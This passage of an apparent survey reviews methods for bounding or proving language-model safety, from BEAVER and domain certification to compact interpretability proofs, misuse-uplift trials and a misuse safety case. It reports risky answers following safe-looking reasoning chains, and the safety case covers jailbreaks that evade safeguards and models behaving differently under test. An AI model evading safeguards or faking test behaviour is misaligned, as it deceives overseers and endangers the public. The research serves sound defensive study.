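| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
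| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

The short privacy responses usually took fewer than 30 forward passes to resolve. On the insecure code task, between 40% and 54% of prompts remained unresolved. Each prompt there took about two minutes, though many could run in parallel.

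"Safe" has a weak meaning here. At a threshold of 0.9, the model may still give a rejected response to a prompt up to 10% of the time. If a user sends that prompt ten times, the chance of at least one rejected response can be as high as 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

The certificates also depend on how the software samples tokens. The counts above are for sampling from the model's unaltered probabilities. When Wadhwa and colleagues verified Qwen3-4B with software that always picks the most likely token, each prompt had only one possible response, so none remained open. On insecure code, with this setting, 85 prompts were risky and 215 were safe.

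The proofs take the computed probabilities as given, but these vary slightly between runs. Three to six of the 300 prompts changed category between two runs of Qwen3-4B with identical settings, because the software serving the model returned different numbers. A prompt close to the threshold can therefore receive a certificate on one run and not on the next.

### Whether it beats sampling

For comparison, Wadhwa and colleagues built a second verifier that samples complete responses and queries the oracle about each one. It adds each new response's exact probability to the accepted or the rejected total. This method is also sound, but it's slow because repeated responses add nothing and every sample requires one forward pass per token, even if it starts the same way as an earlier one.

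Compared with sampling, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many prompts as risky on toxicity, with 4.4 times fewer forward passes. For Gemma-3-12B, BEAVER certified 281 prompts and sampling certified 52. On insecure code, BEAVER certified 1.2 times as many prompts with 1.5 times fewer passes. On privacy, the two verifiers reached nearly the same verdicts, but sampling needed 13 times as many passes.

This comparison makes sampling look weaker than it is, because the sampling verifier also has to produce a proof. An ordinary statistical test only counts how often the oracle rejects a response. The budget of 2,500 forward passes allows at least 78 responses of 32 tokens. If the oracle rejected 25 of them, one could conclude with well over 99% confidence that the model gives bad responses more than 10% of the time. If it rejected none of the first 29, one could conclude with 95% confidence that the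 rate is below 10%, after at most 928 passes. BEAVER used an average of 1,139 passes per prompt on insecure code and still left many prompts unresolved.

The extra work provides certainty, whereas testing hundreds of prompts at 95% confidence will produce some wrong verdicts. A developer might reasonably accept those errors when the threshold is as lenient as 10%.

### Safe reasoning followed by a risky answer

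Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and people often judge whether a model is safe by reading the chain. Wadhwa and colleagues tested whether the answer can be risky when the chain looks safe. They used two reasoning models and ten prompts per task, sampled 50 chains for each prompt, and ran the verifier on the possible answers after each chain.

On insecure code, a chain counted as safe if the oracle accepted the code it drafted. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B wrote 49 safe chains, and 11 of them (22%) were followed by a final answer that was certified risky. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking wrote 164 safe chains, and 80 of them (49%) were followed by a certified risky answer.

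In the cases that Wadhwa and colleagues inspected, the oracle accepted the drafted code because it stopped before the insecure line, which the model then included in its answer. So although these figures seem to show models planning one thing and doing another, the model had not reversed a safe decision in those cases. A reader of the chain would still have missed the risk.

On toxicity, 6 of the DeepSeek model's 103 chains that decided to refuse led to an answer certified risky, as did 9 of the Qwen model's 301. Most of the other answers were not certified safe either. Only one of the Qwen model's was, because a refusal can take many forms, each with a tiny probability. Even if every answer had matched its chain, that would not show whether the model is honest, which the section on deception discusses.

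### Other methods for a single prompt

*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025), which came a few months before BEAVER, applies model checking to generated text. Model checking is an established technique for verifying systems that move between states. The tool treats each partial text as a state, and a scoring program assigns it a number, such as a count of male and female terms. The user writes a query in a formal logic that can express "eventually" and "always", and a model checker computes the probability that the query holds.

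To keep the number of states manageable, the tool follows only the most likely tokens at each step, until their probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.9 or it reaches a maximum number of tokens. It assigns the remaining probability to a single terminal state. The result is exact for this reduced process, but the remaining probability can be large. If the tool keeps exactly 90% at every step, then after ten tokens it has followed only 0.9^10, or 35%, of the probability. Even if it found zero probability of biased text, the other 65% could still contain some. To get an upper bound for the full model, one has to add the remaining probability to the result, as BEAVER does with its unresolved pieces.

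Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, search for harmful responses directly. They collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses to the prompt, average the model's internal vectors for each group, and subtract one average from the other to get a direction associated with harm. Their program then expands partial responses that are likely and aligned with this direction, and adds up the probabilities of the harmful responses it finds.

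If the direction is a poor guide, the program finds less, but its result is still correct. Each harmful response it finds has the probability that the program adds to the total, so the total is a proved lower limit on the chance of harm.

One prompt asked Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, ordinary sampling found no harmful response. The search proved that the probability of a harmful response was at least 4 × 10^-7 (about one in 2.4 million) when the model sampled from its ten most likely tokens at temperature 1. The only upper limit comes from sampling, which shows with 95% confidence that the probability is at most 0.052 (about one in 19).

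A lower bound on the probability of a bad response can show that a prompt is risky, but not that it is safe. Wadhwa and colleagues compared BEAVER with their own implementation of a rival method on 50 prompts per task, and found that BEAVER certified more prompts as risky. The gap was smallest for Qwen3-4B on toxicity (8 prompts compared with 6) and largest for Gemma-3-12B on the same task (47 compared with 20).

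All three methods cover one prompt at a time. This is a severe restriction, because a certificate for one wording gives little evidence about how the model behaves on another. Gross and colleagues found that replacing a word in the prompt with a synonym can change a model's behaviour significantly.

### Statistical guarantees over many prompts

Sampling is one way to cover more prompts. Wadhwa and colleagues drew the 300 prompts in BEAVER's tests at random from a larger collection, which pairs each request with 100 to 200 system prompts assembled from stock personas and instructions. In the insecure code test, for example, the verifier certified Qwen3-4B as risky on 103 of the 300 prompts, so with 95% confidence it would certify the model as risky on between 29% and 40% of the collection.

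Only the lower figure limits the true risk. Open prompts count as not risky in this calculation, although some of them may be, so the true share could exceed 40%. On privacy, at least 42% of the collection is risky for every model. (The paper's introduction claims this for all three tasks, but its own table gives 27% for one model on insecure code and 14% for another on toxicity.)

Wadhwa and colleagues cite other statistical certificates for language models, by Chaudhary and colleagues on bias and knowledge comprehension, Wang and colleagues (2025) on the risks of multi-turn conversations, and Yeon and colleagues (2025) on how agents select tools. The wider scope is valuable because a harmful conversation may contain no single harmful request. But like any guarantee inferred from samples, these certificates don't cover an attacker who searches for a worse prompt.

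### A bound that holds for every prompt

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) want to keep a specialized chatbot, such as a medical one, from answering questions on other subjects. Their guarantee, in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, covers all prompts, whereas erase-and-check covers only prompts that add a few tokens to a request its filter detects.

The VALID method adds a second, much smaller language model, called a guide, which is trained only on text about the permitted subject. The guide does not receive the user's prompt. It only estimates how likely a response is as a piece of writing on that subject, such as medicine.

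Write L(y|x) for the probability that the main model gives response y to prompt x, G(y) for the guide's probability of y, and N for the number of tokens in y. The wrapper samples a response from the main model and releases it only if

L(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) · G(y)

where k is a setting that controls how strict the test is. If the response fails, the wrapper samples again, up to T times in all, and then declines to answer.

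The bound follows in a few lines. A response that fails the test for a given prompt is never released, so its probability is zero. If a response passes, the chance that the main model produces it on any particular try is L(y|x), which the test has just shown to be at most 2^(kN) · G(y). There are at most T tries. For the combined system M, therefore,

M(y|x) ≤ T · 2^(kN) · G(y)

The right-hand side doesn't contain x, so no prompt can push the probability of y above it.

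For a ten-token response with k = 5 and T = 1, the bound is 2^50 × G(y). If the response is about tax fraud, a medical guide might give each token a probability of about 2^-10, so G(y) is about 2^-100 and the bound is about 2^-50, or 10^-15. If the response is ordinary medical advice, the guide might give each token a probability of 2^-3, so G(y) is 2^-30 and the bound is 2^20. Because this is above 1, it doesn't restrict the response, as intended.

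The guarantee bounds the probability of each response separately. Tax fraud can be described in an enormous number of ways, and the bounds for all of them may add up to far more than 1. The bound on the total probability of all off-topic responses of length N is T · 2^(kN) times the guide's probability of producing one. In the example, this total bound is below 1 only if the guide goes off topic less than once in 10^15 responses. Emde and colleagues accept that they can't bound the total. They instead take the largest individual bound over a finite test set of off-topic responses and call it a domain certificate.

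They suggest that a company answering ten requests per second could choose a limit of about 10^-9 if it can tolerate one response from the test set per year. This limit is too high, because it applies to each response in the set separately. If the set contained 1,000 responses, the model could produce as many as 1,000 of them a year.

The guide adds a little compute by the standards of large models. For the medical chatbot, the main model was Llama-3-8B, and the guide had 184 million weights. Emde and colleagues trained the guide from scratch on about 200,000 medical questions and answers, then trained it further on the main model's responses. The wrapper has to run the guide on every candidate response, and repeated tries multiply the compute needed for generation.

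The wrapper's larger drawback is that it rejects good answers. With a limit of 10^-5, it rejected 15% of medical test responses. The unrestricted model scored 73.4% on a medical benchmark. With rejected answers counted as wrong, the score fell to 66.7% at a limit of 10^-5 and to 47.7% at 10^-10.

The guide scores a response without using the prompt, which makes the bound possible but also limits what the method can detect. Emde and colleagues give the example of "Once a year", which is a good answer to a question about tax returns and a terrible one to a question about showering. They also think that a small guide often can't distinguish a sentence from a similar one with the opposite meaning. The guarantee mostly doesn't cover dangerous medical advice, because such advice is still medical writing.

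### What deployment demands

Suppose a developer had proved, for every prompt its users send, that the probability of a violation is at most one in a thousand. Over a million queries the expected number of violations could still be

1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000

This holds whether or not the queries are independent. To bring the expected number of bad responses down to one, the developer would need a bound of one in a million per query.

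In practice most prompts would have no proof at all. Suppose the developer draws 1,000 prompts at random from its traffic and manages to certify every one at the level of one in a thousand. With 95% confidence, at most 0.3% of the traffic fails to meet that level, but nothing limits how badly the model behaves on that 0.3%. The overall bound on the violation rate is then

0.997 × 0.001 + 0.003 × 1 ≈ 0.004

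or 4,000 expected violations in a million queries, most of them from prompts nobody examined.

Safety cases for catastrophic harm need far smaller bounds. Buhl and colleagues use a probability of 10^-7 per year as an illustrative objective. If a model answers a billion queries a year and one violation in a billion leads to catastrophe, the bound per query has to be 10^-7. If one violation in a thousand leads to catastrophe, the bound has to be 10^-13.

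### Why long responses and rare events are expensive

A single bad response shows that a model can misbehave, but showing that it misbehaves less than once in a million times requires checking responses that together account for all but a millionth of the probability. The number of responses over which this probability is spread grows quickly with response length.

Suppose a model always gives each of two tokens a probability of one half. After ten tokens there are 1,024 partial responses, each with a probability just under 0.001. At a tolerance of 0.001, BEAVER would expand the 1,023 shorter ones, whose probabilities are above that level, and then stop. If no response had ended by then, all of the probability would still be unresolved, and the bounds would still be 0 and 1.

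The same problem arises for confident models, but at longer response lengths. If the most likely token always has a probability of 0.9, the most likely 16-token response has a probability of 0.19. This falls to 0.03 at 32 tokens and to less than one in a billion at 200 tokens.

The verifier can give up on a branch early when a violation is permanent, as with toxicity, where a single toxic phrase settles the matter. This helps to certify prompts as risky. To certify one as safe, it has to reach the ends of responses. Wadhwa and colleagues ran Qwen3-4B on the insecure-code prompts at three tolerances:

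| Tolerance | Average forward passes per prompt | Average gap between the limits | Prompts still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 219 | 0.393 | 176 |
| 0.001 | 1,161 | 0.247 | 143 |
| 0.0001 | 6,126 | 0.153 | 99 |

Each tenfold reduction in tolerance requires about five times as many forward passes and removes less than 40% of the gap. If both trends continued, reducing the average gap to one in a thousand would take around 300 billion forward passes per prompt, but three rows are too few to establish that they would. These figures are for responses of at most 32 tokens, whereas a coding agent may write thousands. Wadhwa and colleagues describe longer generation as the natural next step and acknowledge that the search space explodes as responses get longer.

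Sampling scales better with response length, since each extra token adds only one forward pass per sample, but it still takes many samples to bound the probability of a rare event. Supporting a bound of one in a million at 95% confidence takes about three million responses to the same prompt, none of them bad.

### Dependence on the oracle

All of these bounds describe what an oracle accepts, except domain certification, where the guide plays a similar role. For the explosives prompt, Nazeri and colleagues used an oracle that rejects any response containing one of three chemical names. It would count a refusal that mentioned one of these names as harmful, and correct instructions that used chemical formulas instead of these names as harmless. One response it flagged listed glyceryl trinitrate as an ingredient of nitroglycerin, although the two are the same substance.

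Trained classifiers are more flexible, but somebody has to choose where to draw the line. In an earlier set of tests by Wadhwa and colleagues, raising Detoxify's threshold from 0.4 to 0.8 cut the number of risky prompts for Llama-3.1-8B from 243 to 201 out of 318. Each count is correct for its own definition of toxicity. Wadhwa and colleagues reply that benchmarks and red teams use the same oracles, so unreliable oracles would undermine every kind of evaluation. That is fair, but a proof that claims a tiny probability has more to lose. The true risk satisfies

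(probability of a truly bad response) ≤ (probability that the oracle rejects) + (probability that the oracle accepts a bad response)

and a verifier bounds only the first term on the right. If a model gives a truly bad response once in a thousand times and the oracle misses a tenth of them, the second term is one in ten thousand, and searching more of the tree won't reduce it.

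## Proofs about the internal algorithms of small transformers

BEAVER and similar search methods run a model on one text after another and make no use of how it works inside. If a model solves its task by a simple method, a proof could use that method to cover many inputs at once. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of such methods, which researchers recover by taking a model's weights apart. It usually ends in an informal explanation. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned explanations of this kind into proofs. (They are not the Gross and colleagues who applied model checking to generated text.)

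Proofs about the internal algorithms of small transformers cover all of a model's possible inputs, whereas a robustness certificate covers only inputs near one text. A typical result is a deterministic guarantee that the model answers at least 95% of its possible inputs correctly.

### A transformer that finds the largest number

The task is to read K numbers between 0 and 63 and return the largest. With K = 4, there are 64^4, or about 17 million, possible inputs. Each transformer has one layer with one attention head, no feed-forward part, and about 8,300 weights, calculated from its dimensions. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of them from different random starting points, and their average accuracy was 99.92%.

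In these models, three parts contribute to the score of each possible answer:

- The attention circuit gives more weight to larger numbers. Raising a number by one multiplies its weight by about 3.4, almost regardless of the order of the numbers or which one comes last.
- The output circuit copies. Full attention to a number raises that number's own score by about 22 more than it raises the average other score.
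- The direct path carries the last number's embedding straight to the output, where it changes scores by about 2.5.

With these averages, on the input 12, 41, 40, 5, the number 41 gets about 77% of the attention and 40 gets nearly all the rest. As a result, 41 scores about 12 higher than 40, and the direct path is too weak to change the answer. On the input 41, 40, 40, 40, the three copies of 40 together get 47% of the attention, so the lead shrinks to about 1.5 and the direct path could reverse the answer. It is a good summary to say that the model attends to the largest number and copies it, but a proof also has to bound the effects of everything this summary omits.

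### From an explanation to a proof

Each proof uses a program that computes a lower bound on a model's accuracy from its weights, and a mathematical argument that the bound is valid whatever the weights are. A record of the program's run on a particular model completes the proof, so the proof's length is roughly the number of operations in the run. If the explanation behind the program is wrong for some model, the bound is low but still valid.

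The simplest program runs the model on every input. This gives the exact accuracy, but each extra number in the list means 64 times as many inputs to run.

A faster program checks only inputs with at most three different numbers. Suppose the largest number is 40, the last is 12 and the other two are 5 and 9. The right answer beats a given wrong answer if a sum of terms, one from each position, is positive. (Ataei's method for a fixed query uses the same rearrangement.) If 5 adds less than 9 to the sum, replacing the 9 with a second 5 gives an input that is at least as hard as the original. The program therefore checks the versions with two 5s and with two 9s, and assumes the worst order in each case. It needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force and proves an average accuracy of 95.3%. The proven figure is not higher because the program counts an input as wrong whenever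 one of its simplified versions might fail.

Even faster programs treat all numbers well below the largest as one group and assume the worst case for that group. They also bound parts of the calculation separately, which makes the final bound looser for the same reason that interval bounds are loose. Suppose one part of a score is 5 when some number y is 1 and 0 when y is 2, and a second part is the reverse. The total is always 5, but the two separate minimums add up to 0. Gross and colleagues avoid most of this loss by moving the second part's average for each value of y into the first part before taking the minimums. This doubled the accuracy they could prove with about the same amount of computation.

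The table of attention scores for every pair of numbers is almost entirely the product of one column and one row. This component is about 620 times as large as the next largest, so the program can take another shortcut by computing with it alone and bounding the remainder.

| Strategy, for K = 4 | Operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 2^47 (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| At most three different numbers | 2^25 (34 million) | 95.3% |
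| Grouped numbers, separate bounds | 2^21 (2 million) | 34.9% |
| The same, with averages moved | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| Also simplified attention scores | 2^22 | 67.5% |
| The same, with a cruder bound on the residue | 2^22 | 28.4% |
| Simplified direct path, with a cruder bound on the residue | 2^21 | 0.0003% |

The simplifications in the last three rows save little or no computation here. Gross and colleagues found no shortcut for the output circuit, so the program still has to multiply out that circuit's matrices.

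The main saving in computation comes with longer lists. For K = 20, brute force would take about 2^148 operations, or 2^70 times as many as training GPT-3 took. The program that checks three different numbers ran in under two minutes and proved an average accuracy of at least 88.4%. The true accuracy, estimated by sampling, is about 99.5%.

The proofs establish nothing about the remaining 11.6% of inputs. They also depend on a one-line definition of the right answer. The method can use any other formally specified measure of performance in place of accuracy.

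### Structureless errors

The residue in the attention scores is small, but computing it requires multiplying several matrices. To shorten the proof, Gross and colleagues tried simplifying each matrix before the multiplication. Each simplification left its own small residue, which they call a structureless error. Without information about how these errors combine, the program had to use the worst case at each step. The resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual combined error, which made the proved accuracy trivial.

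The gap between the worst case and the typical size can grow quickly as matrices are multiplied. If two 32-by-32 matrices have entries of 1 or −1 chosen at random, each entry of their product is a sum of 32 terms that mostly cancel. Its typical size is about 5.7 (the square root of 32), while the worst case is 32. Each further multiplication by such a matrix widens the gap by another factor of 5.7, so after three multiplications the worst case is about 180 times the typical size. For matrices as wide as GPT-2 small's 768-number vectors, the factor would be nearly 28. Multiplying everything out would give the true size, but a compact proof is meant to avoid that work.

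Better mathematics may not remove this obstacle. Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why the errors don't build up, in which case there may be no short proof either.

One possible remedy is to fine-tune the network to suppress this kind of noise. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), Gross mentioned projects that do this and described the noise as the easiest version of the biggest problem. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) listed a paper on this approach by Jaburi, Gross and others as forthcoming, and called scaling compact proofs to much larger models an open problem. A proof obtained this way would apply to the fine-tuned network, so a developer would have to deploy that network.

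Another remedy is to estimate the typical case instead of the worst case, but the result is then no longer a proof. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) funded the work on compact proofs, but it considers provable guarantees for large networks "unworkable as a long-term goal" and sees the proofs as a starting point for alternatives.

### Using proofs to test explanations

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used compact proofs to settle a disagreement between two earlier research teams, who had explained the same kind of network differently. Given two ways to reorder five objects, the network must output the single reordering that has the same effect as doing both. These networks have one hidden layer and no attention, so they are not transformers.

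Wu and colleagues found a further pattern in the weights, and their program uses it to build an idealized network that follows the pattern exactly. By symmetry, the right answer leads by the same margin on all 14,400 inputs to the idealized network, so running it once is enough to find the margin. The program also bounds how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealized ones on each input. For example, if the margin is 10 and the differences can reduce it by at most 7, the real network must also be right. If they could reduce it by 12, the input does not count towards the proved accuracy.

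Across 100 networks, the program proved an accuracy near 100% for about half and 0% for the others. It took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. Inspection showed that many of the failures were networks that didn't fit the explanation. For the 55 networks that did fit, the average proved accuracy was 91.7%.

A program based on one of the earlier explanations proved nothing about any of the 100 networks. Experiments that altered the networks had been less discriminating, because they gave similar results even on a network where that explanation could not hold. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a failed proof is only weak evidence against an explanation, since their program may have used looser bounds than necessary.

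Researchers have also applied the method to transformers with a feed-forward part. Wu and colleagues cite work by Yip and colleagues on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. Yip's group found that the nonlinear functions approximate an integral, and used this to bound the model's error without checking every combination of inputs.

All these proofs depend on people writing a new argument for each kind of model, which *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies as the main obstacle to proofs about larger models. It proposes starting from a sparse crosscoder, a second network trained to describe the model's internal values using a list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The features are shared across layers, which should make it easier to follow a calculation from one layer to the next. The paper analyzes an attention calculation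 this way but does not work out how to turn the analysis into a formal proof.

### Verifying a program instead of a network

If trained weights are too messy to reason about, one can look for a readable program that does the same task. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) uses C-RASP, a small language designed to express what transformers can compute. C-RASP programs count the earlier positions in a text that meet some condition, and compare the counts. For example, a program can test whether brackets balance by counting opening and closing brackets as it reads. It accepts the text if the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones and the two counts are equal at the end.

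Jiang and colleagues translate C-RASP programs into Lustre, a language for embedded control systems, and pass them to an existing model checker. The checker can prove that two programs accept exactly the same texts, however long those texts are. No algorithm can settle every such question about C-RASP, so the checker sometimes runs out of time.

They also search for programs automatically. The search changes one rule of a program at a time and favours changes that reduce errors on 1,000 labelled examples. For balanced brackets, it found a program that was right on 99.5% of the held-out test examples, so the program was not fully correct. In a second experiment, they supplied a correct program and searched for a smaller equivalent. Whenever a candidate failed the equivalence check, the checker returned a text on which the two programs differed, and the search added it to the examples. After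 21 rounds, the checker proved that the smaller bracket program was equivalent to the original. This procedure succeeded on 15 of 18 tasks within the five-minute limit.

The theorems apply to the programs. Jiang and colleagues' search works directly from examples, "without going through a transformer", so it proves nothing about any trained network. A conjecture links C-RASP to the tasks that transformers can learn and then perform on longer texts. Even if it is true, a particular transformer trained on brackets may have learned something other than the program. Known translations from transformers into C-RASP cover only idealized transformers.

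In 2023, Friedman and colleagues instead restricted a transformer's architecture and weights before training so that they could extract a readable program afterwards. If the extracted program matches the network exactly, a proof about one also applies to the other. Jiang and colleagues know of no such method for C-RASP, for which suitable restrictions are hard to find.

### Extracting a weighted automaton

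*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) proposes deriving the replacement from the transformer itself, by converting it into a weighted automaton. This resembles the automaton that tracked prices during constrained decoding, except that each arrow carries a number. To score a text, one multiplies the numbers along each path that spells it and adds up the products. Established algorithms can compare and analyse such automata.

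They start from a simplified transformer with one attention layer, no feed-forward part and no information about positions. Attention is a weighted average, so a program can compute it by reading the tokens in order and updating a running average and the total weight so far. (As printed, the construction divides by the total weight twice, but removing the last division corrects it.)

The next step is to build a large table with a row for each possible beginning of a text and a column for each possible ending. Each entry is the model's output on the two joined together. If every row is a combination of the same five rows, an automaton with five states reproduces the outputs exactly for texts up to a chosen length. Otherwise, the automaton only approximates them, with an error proportional to the part of the table it leaves out.

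A proof about the automaton limits what the transformer can do only if that error has a known bound. Suppose the automaton gives bad texts a total probability of 0.001, and its probabilities differ from the transformer's by at most 0.01 in total. Then the transformer gives bad texts a total probability of at most 0.011.

The method cannot handle realistic vocabularies because its table becomes too large. With 50,000 tokens and beginnings of up to two tokens, the table already has about 2.5 billion rows and as many columns. Agarwal and colleagues regard this exponential growth as a basic obstacle, and they have not implemented the method on a real transformer.

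They also propose a test that needs only samples of a model's output, so it could be applied to a proprietary chatbot. The test compares the samples with a known automaton and accepts or rejects the hypothesis that the model is close to it. The result would be a statistical guarantee. The number of samples needed grows almost as fast as the number of possible texts up to the length limit. The theorem is also stated too strongly. According to it, the test will, with high probability, accept every model whose distance from the automaton is below a threshold and reject every model above it, but no fixed number of samples can separate distances just below the threshold from distances just above it.

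Even without this flaw, the test would be of limited use for rare events. With a threshold of 0.01, it could accept a model that gives a dangerous reply four times in a thousand, even though the automaton never gives that reply.

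## Misuse uplift as a property to verify

The specifications in the previous sections describe texts, labels and calculations. Misuse uplift concerns what people manage to do in the world after using a model. For a given person and a given harm, it is the difference between two probabilities:

uplift = P(the person causes the harm, with the model) − P(the person causes the harm, without it)

Suppose someone has a 1% chance of success without the model and a 3% chance with it. The uplift is two percentage points. If a free online course later raises the chance without the model to 3%, and the model adds nothing beyond what the course teaches, the uplift falls to zero. If the only supplier of an essential material stops selling it, both probabilities fall to zero, and so does the uplift.

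The model's weights are the same in all three cases. A bound derived from the weights alone would have to hold in the worst of them, so it would be useful only for a model that gives people almost no information, such as one that returns an empty reply to every prompt. The definition also depends on the factors covered by the five questions in the first section.

| Question | Answer for uplift |
|---|---|
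| What object does the result cover? | The model and its wrapper, together with everything else the person could use |
| Which inputs? | Every series of conversations that anyone in scope might have, over weeks or months |
| What property? | The person's chance of causing the harm rises by no more than a set amount |
| With what certainty? | Statistical at best, and often only expert judgment |
| On what assumptions? | Who the people are, what skills and materials they have, and what they could learn elsewhere |

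A verifier can take the weights and the wrapper as input, but nobody has a mathematical description of the rest.

### A randomized trial with novices

Nobody can observe the same person both with and without a model, so researchers compare groups. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is a randomized trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Of these, 77 were assigned to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without instructors on five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks.

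Four people with language models completed the tasks (5.2%), as did five people without them (6.6%). The measured uplift is therefore −1.4 percentage points. Because so few people succeeded, a standard calculation from these counts gives a wide 95% confidence interval, from about −10 to +7 points. Success was 0.79 times as likely with the models, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with the models and 18.8% without. At the 6.6% rate they saw without the models, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

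Other results favoured the models. In cell culture, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The group with models also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

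The trial's conditions limit the conclusions it supports. The laboratory was fully equipped, the materials were in stock, and some tasks were simpler than their real counterparts. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial did not test those safeguards. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. The result is also old, since the newest Claude model in the trial was Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 became available only on day 28.

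A larger trial with current models would help, but no feasible trial could detect a very small uplift. If 6.6% of people succeed unaided, detecting an uplift of 0.1 percentage points would take about a million participants in each group.

### Expert judgment and Anthropic's thresholds

Developers release models too often to run an eight-week trial for each, so they rely mostly on expert judgment and automated tests. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use weapons with catastrophic potential. It has CB-2 capabilities if it could replace the rare specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a novel weapon.

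Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, according to the model's *System Card* (22 September 2026). The company found only modest differences from an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and no improvement in several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. It released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as Claude Fable 5.1, the public version of Mythos 5.1.

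Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the models' weaknesses as a lack of novel ideas, poor strategic judgment, poor technical calibration and mistakes that only an expert would catch. To test for uplift, the company had experts develop harmful scenarios with a version of the model that had most of its refusals removed, then rate its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights worthy of a world-leading expert). The median rating from biologists was 2. Two chemists rated it as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0.

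In another exercise, five biologists each paired with a language-model specialist to plan the defence of a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of plant-disease specialists from those of general microbiologists. Seven of the nine participants who answered thought the task would have been impossible without the model. For Claude Opus 5, released in July, Anthropic ran only automated tests and acknowledged that these may miss some of the ways models help with real research.

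Anthropic reached the same verdict on CB-2 for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. According to an extract quoted in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Thezvi agreed with the verdict but complained that nobody knows what higher number would have changed it. Until someone specifies that number, CB-2 is a matter of judgment, and a verification procedure has no exact condition to check.

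### A safety case for misuse safeguards

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that the relevant safety arguments for misuse are inability and control. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through a control argument for a hypothetical assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm. The safeguards include refusal training, classifiers that check requests and replies, identity checks, account bans and rewards for reporting jailbreaks (ways around the safeguards).

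They estimate uplift from the time an attacker needs. The expected harm per year is

risk = (attempts per year) × (damage per success) × (average chance of success per attempt)

and uplift is the risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant. (As printed, the formula for the second risk uses the wrong success curve, but the text defines the right one.) A red team measures how long it takes to get past the safeguards, and the model treats this time as a delay.

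Suppose there are 20 attempts a year, and every attacker gives up after 100 days. Without an assistant, each attempt has a 1% chance of success. With an assistant without safeguards, the chance is 1.5% after 60 days and 3% after 100. If safeguards take an attacker 40 days to evade, only 60 days of useful work remain, and the chance is 1.5%. The uplift is then half a percentage point per attempt, or 0.1 extra successes a year, compared with 0.4 without safeguards.

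The table sets out the claims in the safety case. The last column is not part of Clymer and colleagues' argument.

| Claim | Evidence they offer | What a formal certificate could add |
|---|---|---|
| C0: The assistant does not raise the risk of a class of harm above a threshold | All the claims below | Nothing directly |
| C1: It could do so only by helping novices along one particular route | Expert assessment of capability tests | Nothing |
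| C2: Risk along that route stays below the threshold if safeguards and policies are in place | Claims C2.1 to C2.3 | Nothing directly |
| C2.1: The developer corrects a dangerous deployment within a month | Written policies | **A proof that the software for cutting off access works** |
| C2.2: The evaluations do not underestimate risk over the next month | The next seven claims | Nothing directly |
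| – The test requests are representative | Expert assessment | Nothing |
| – The tested safeguards are no stronger than the deployed ones | Comparison of the two set-ups | **A proof that every request and reply passes through the filters** |
| – The red team is more capable than novice attackers | Its credentials, pay and resources | **A proof that a whole class of attacks fails, however skilled the attacker** |
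| – The model behaves in tests as it does in deployment | Reasons why faking, poisoned data or rare failures are unlikely | **In principle, a proof that covers every input** |
| – The time cost of account bans is not overestimated | A separate red team and expert adjustments | Nothing |
| – The uplift model does not underestimate current risk | Expert assessment | A check of the arithmetic |
| – It also bounds the risk if safeguards suddenly fail | Simulations based on expert assumptions | A check of the arithmetic |
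| C2.3: The forecast risk is below the threshold | The calculation above | A check of the arithmetic |
| C3: The safeguards stay in place | Commitments, and the view that no outsider is likely to remove them | **A proof about access controls, but not about the developer's decisions** |

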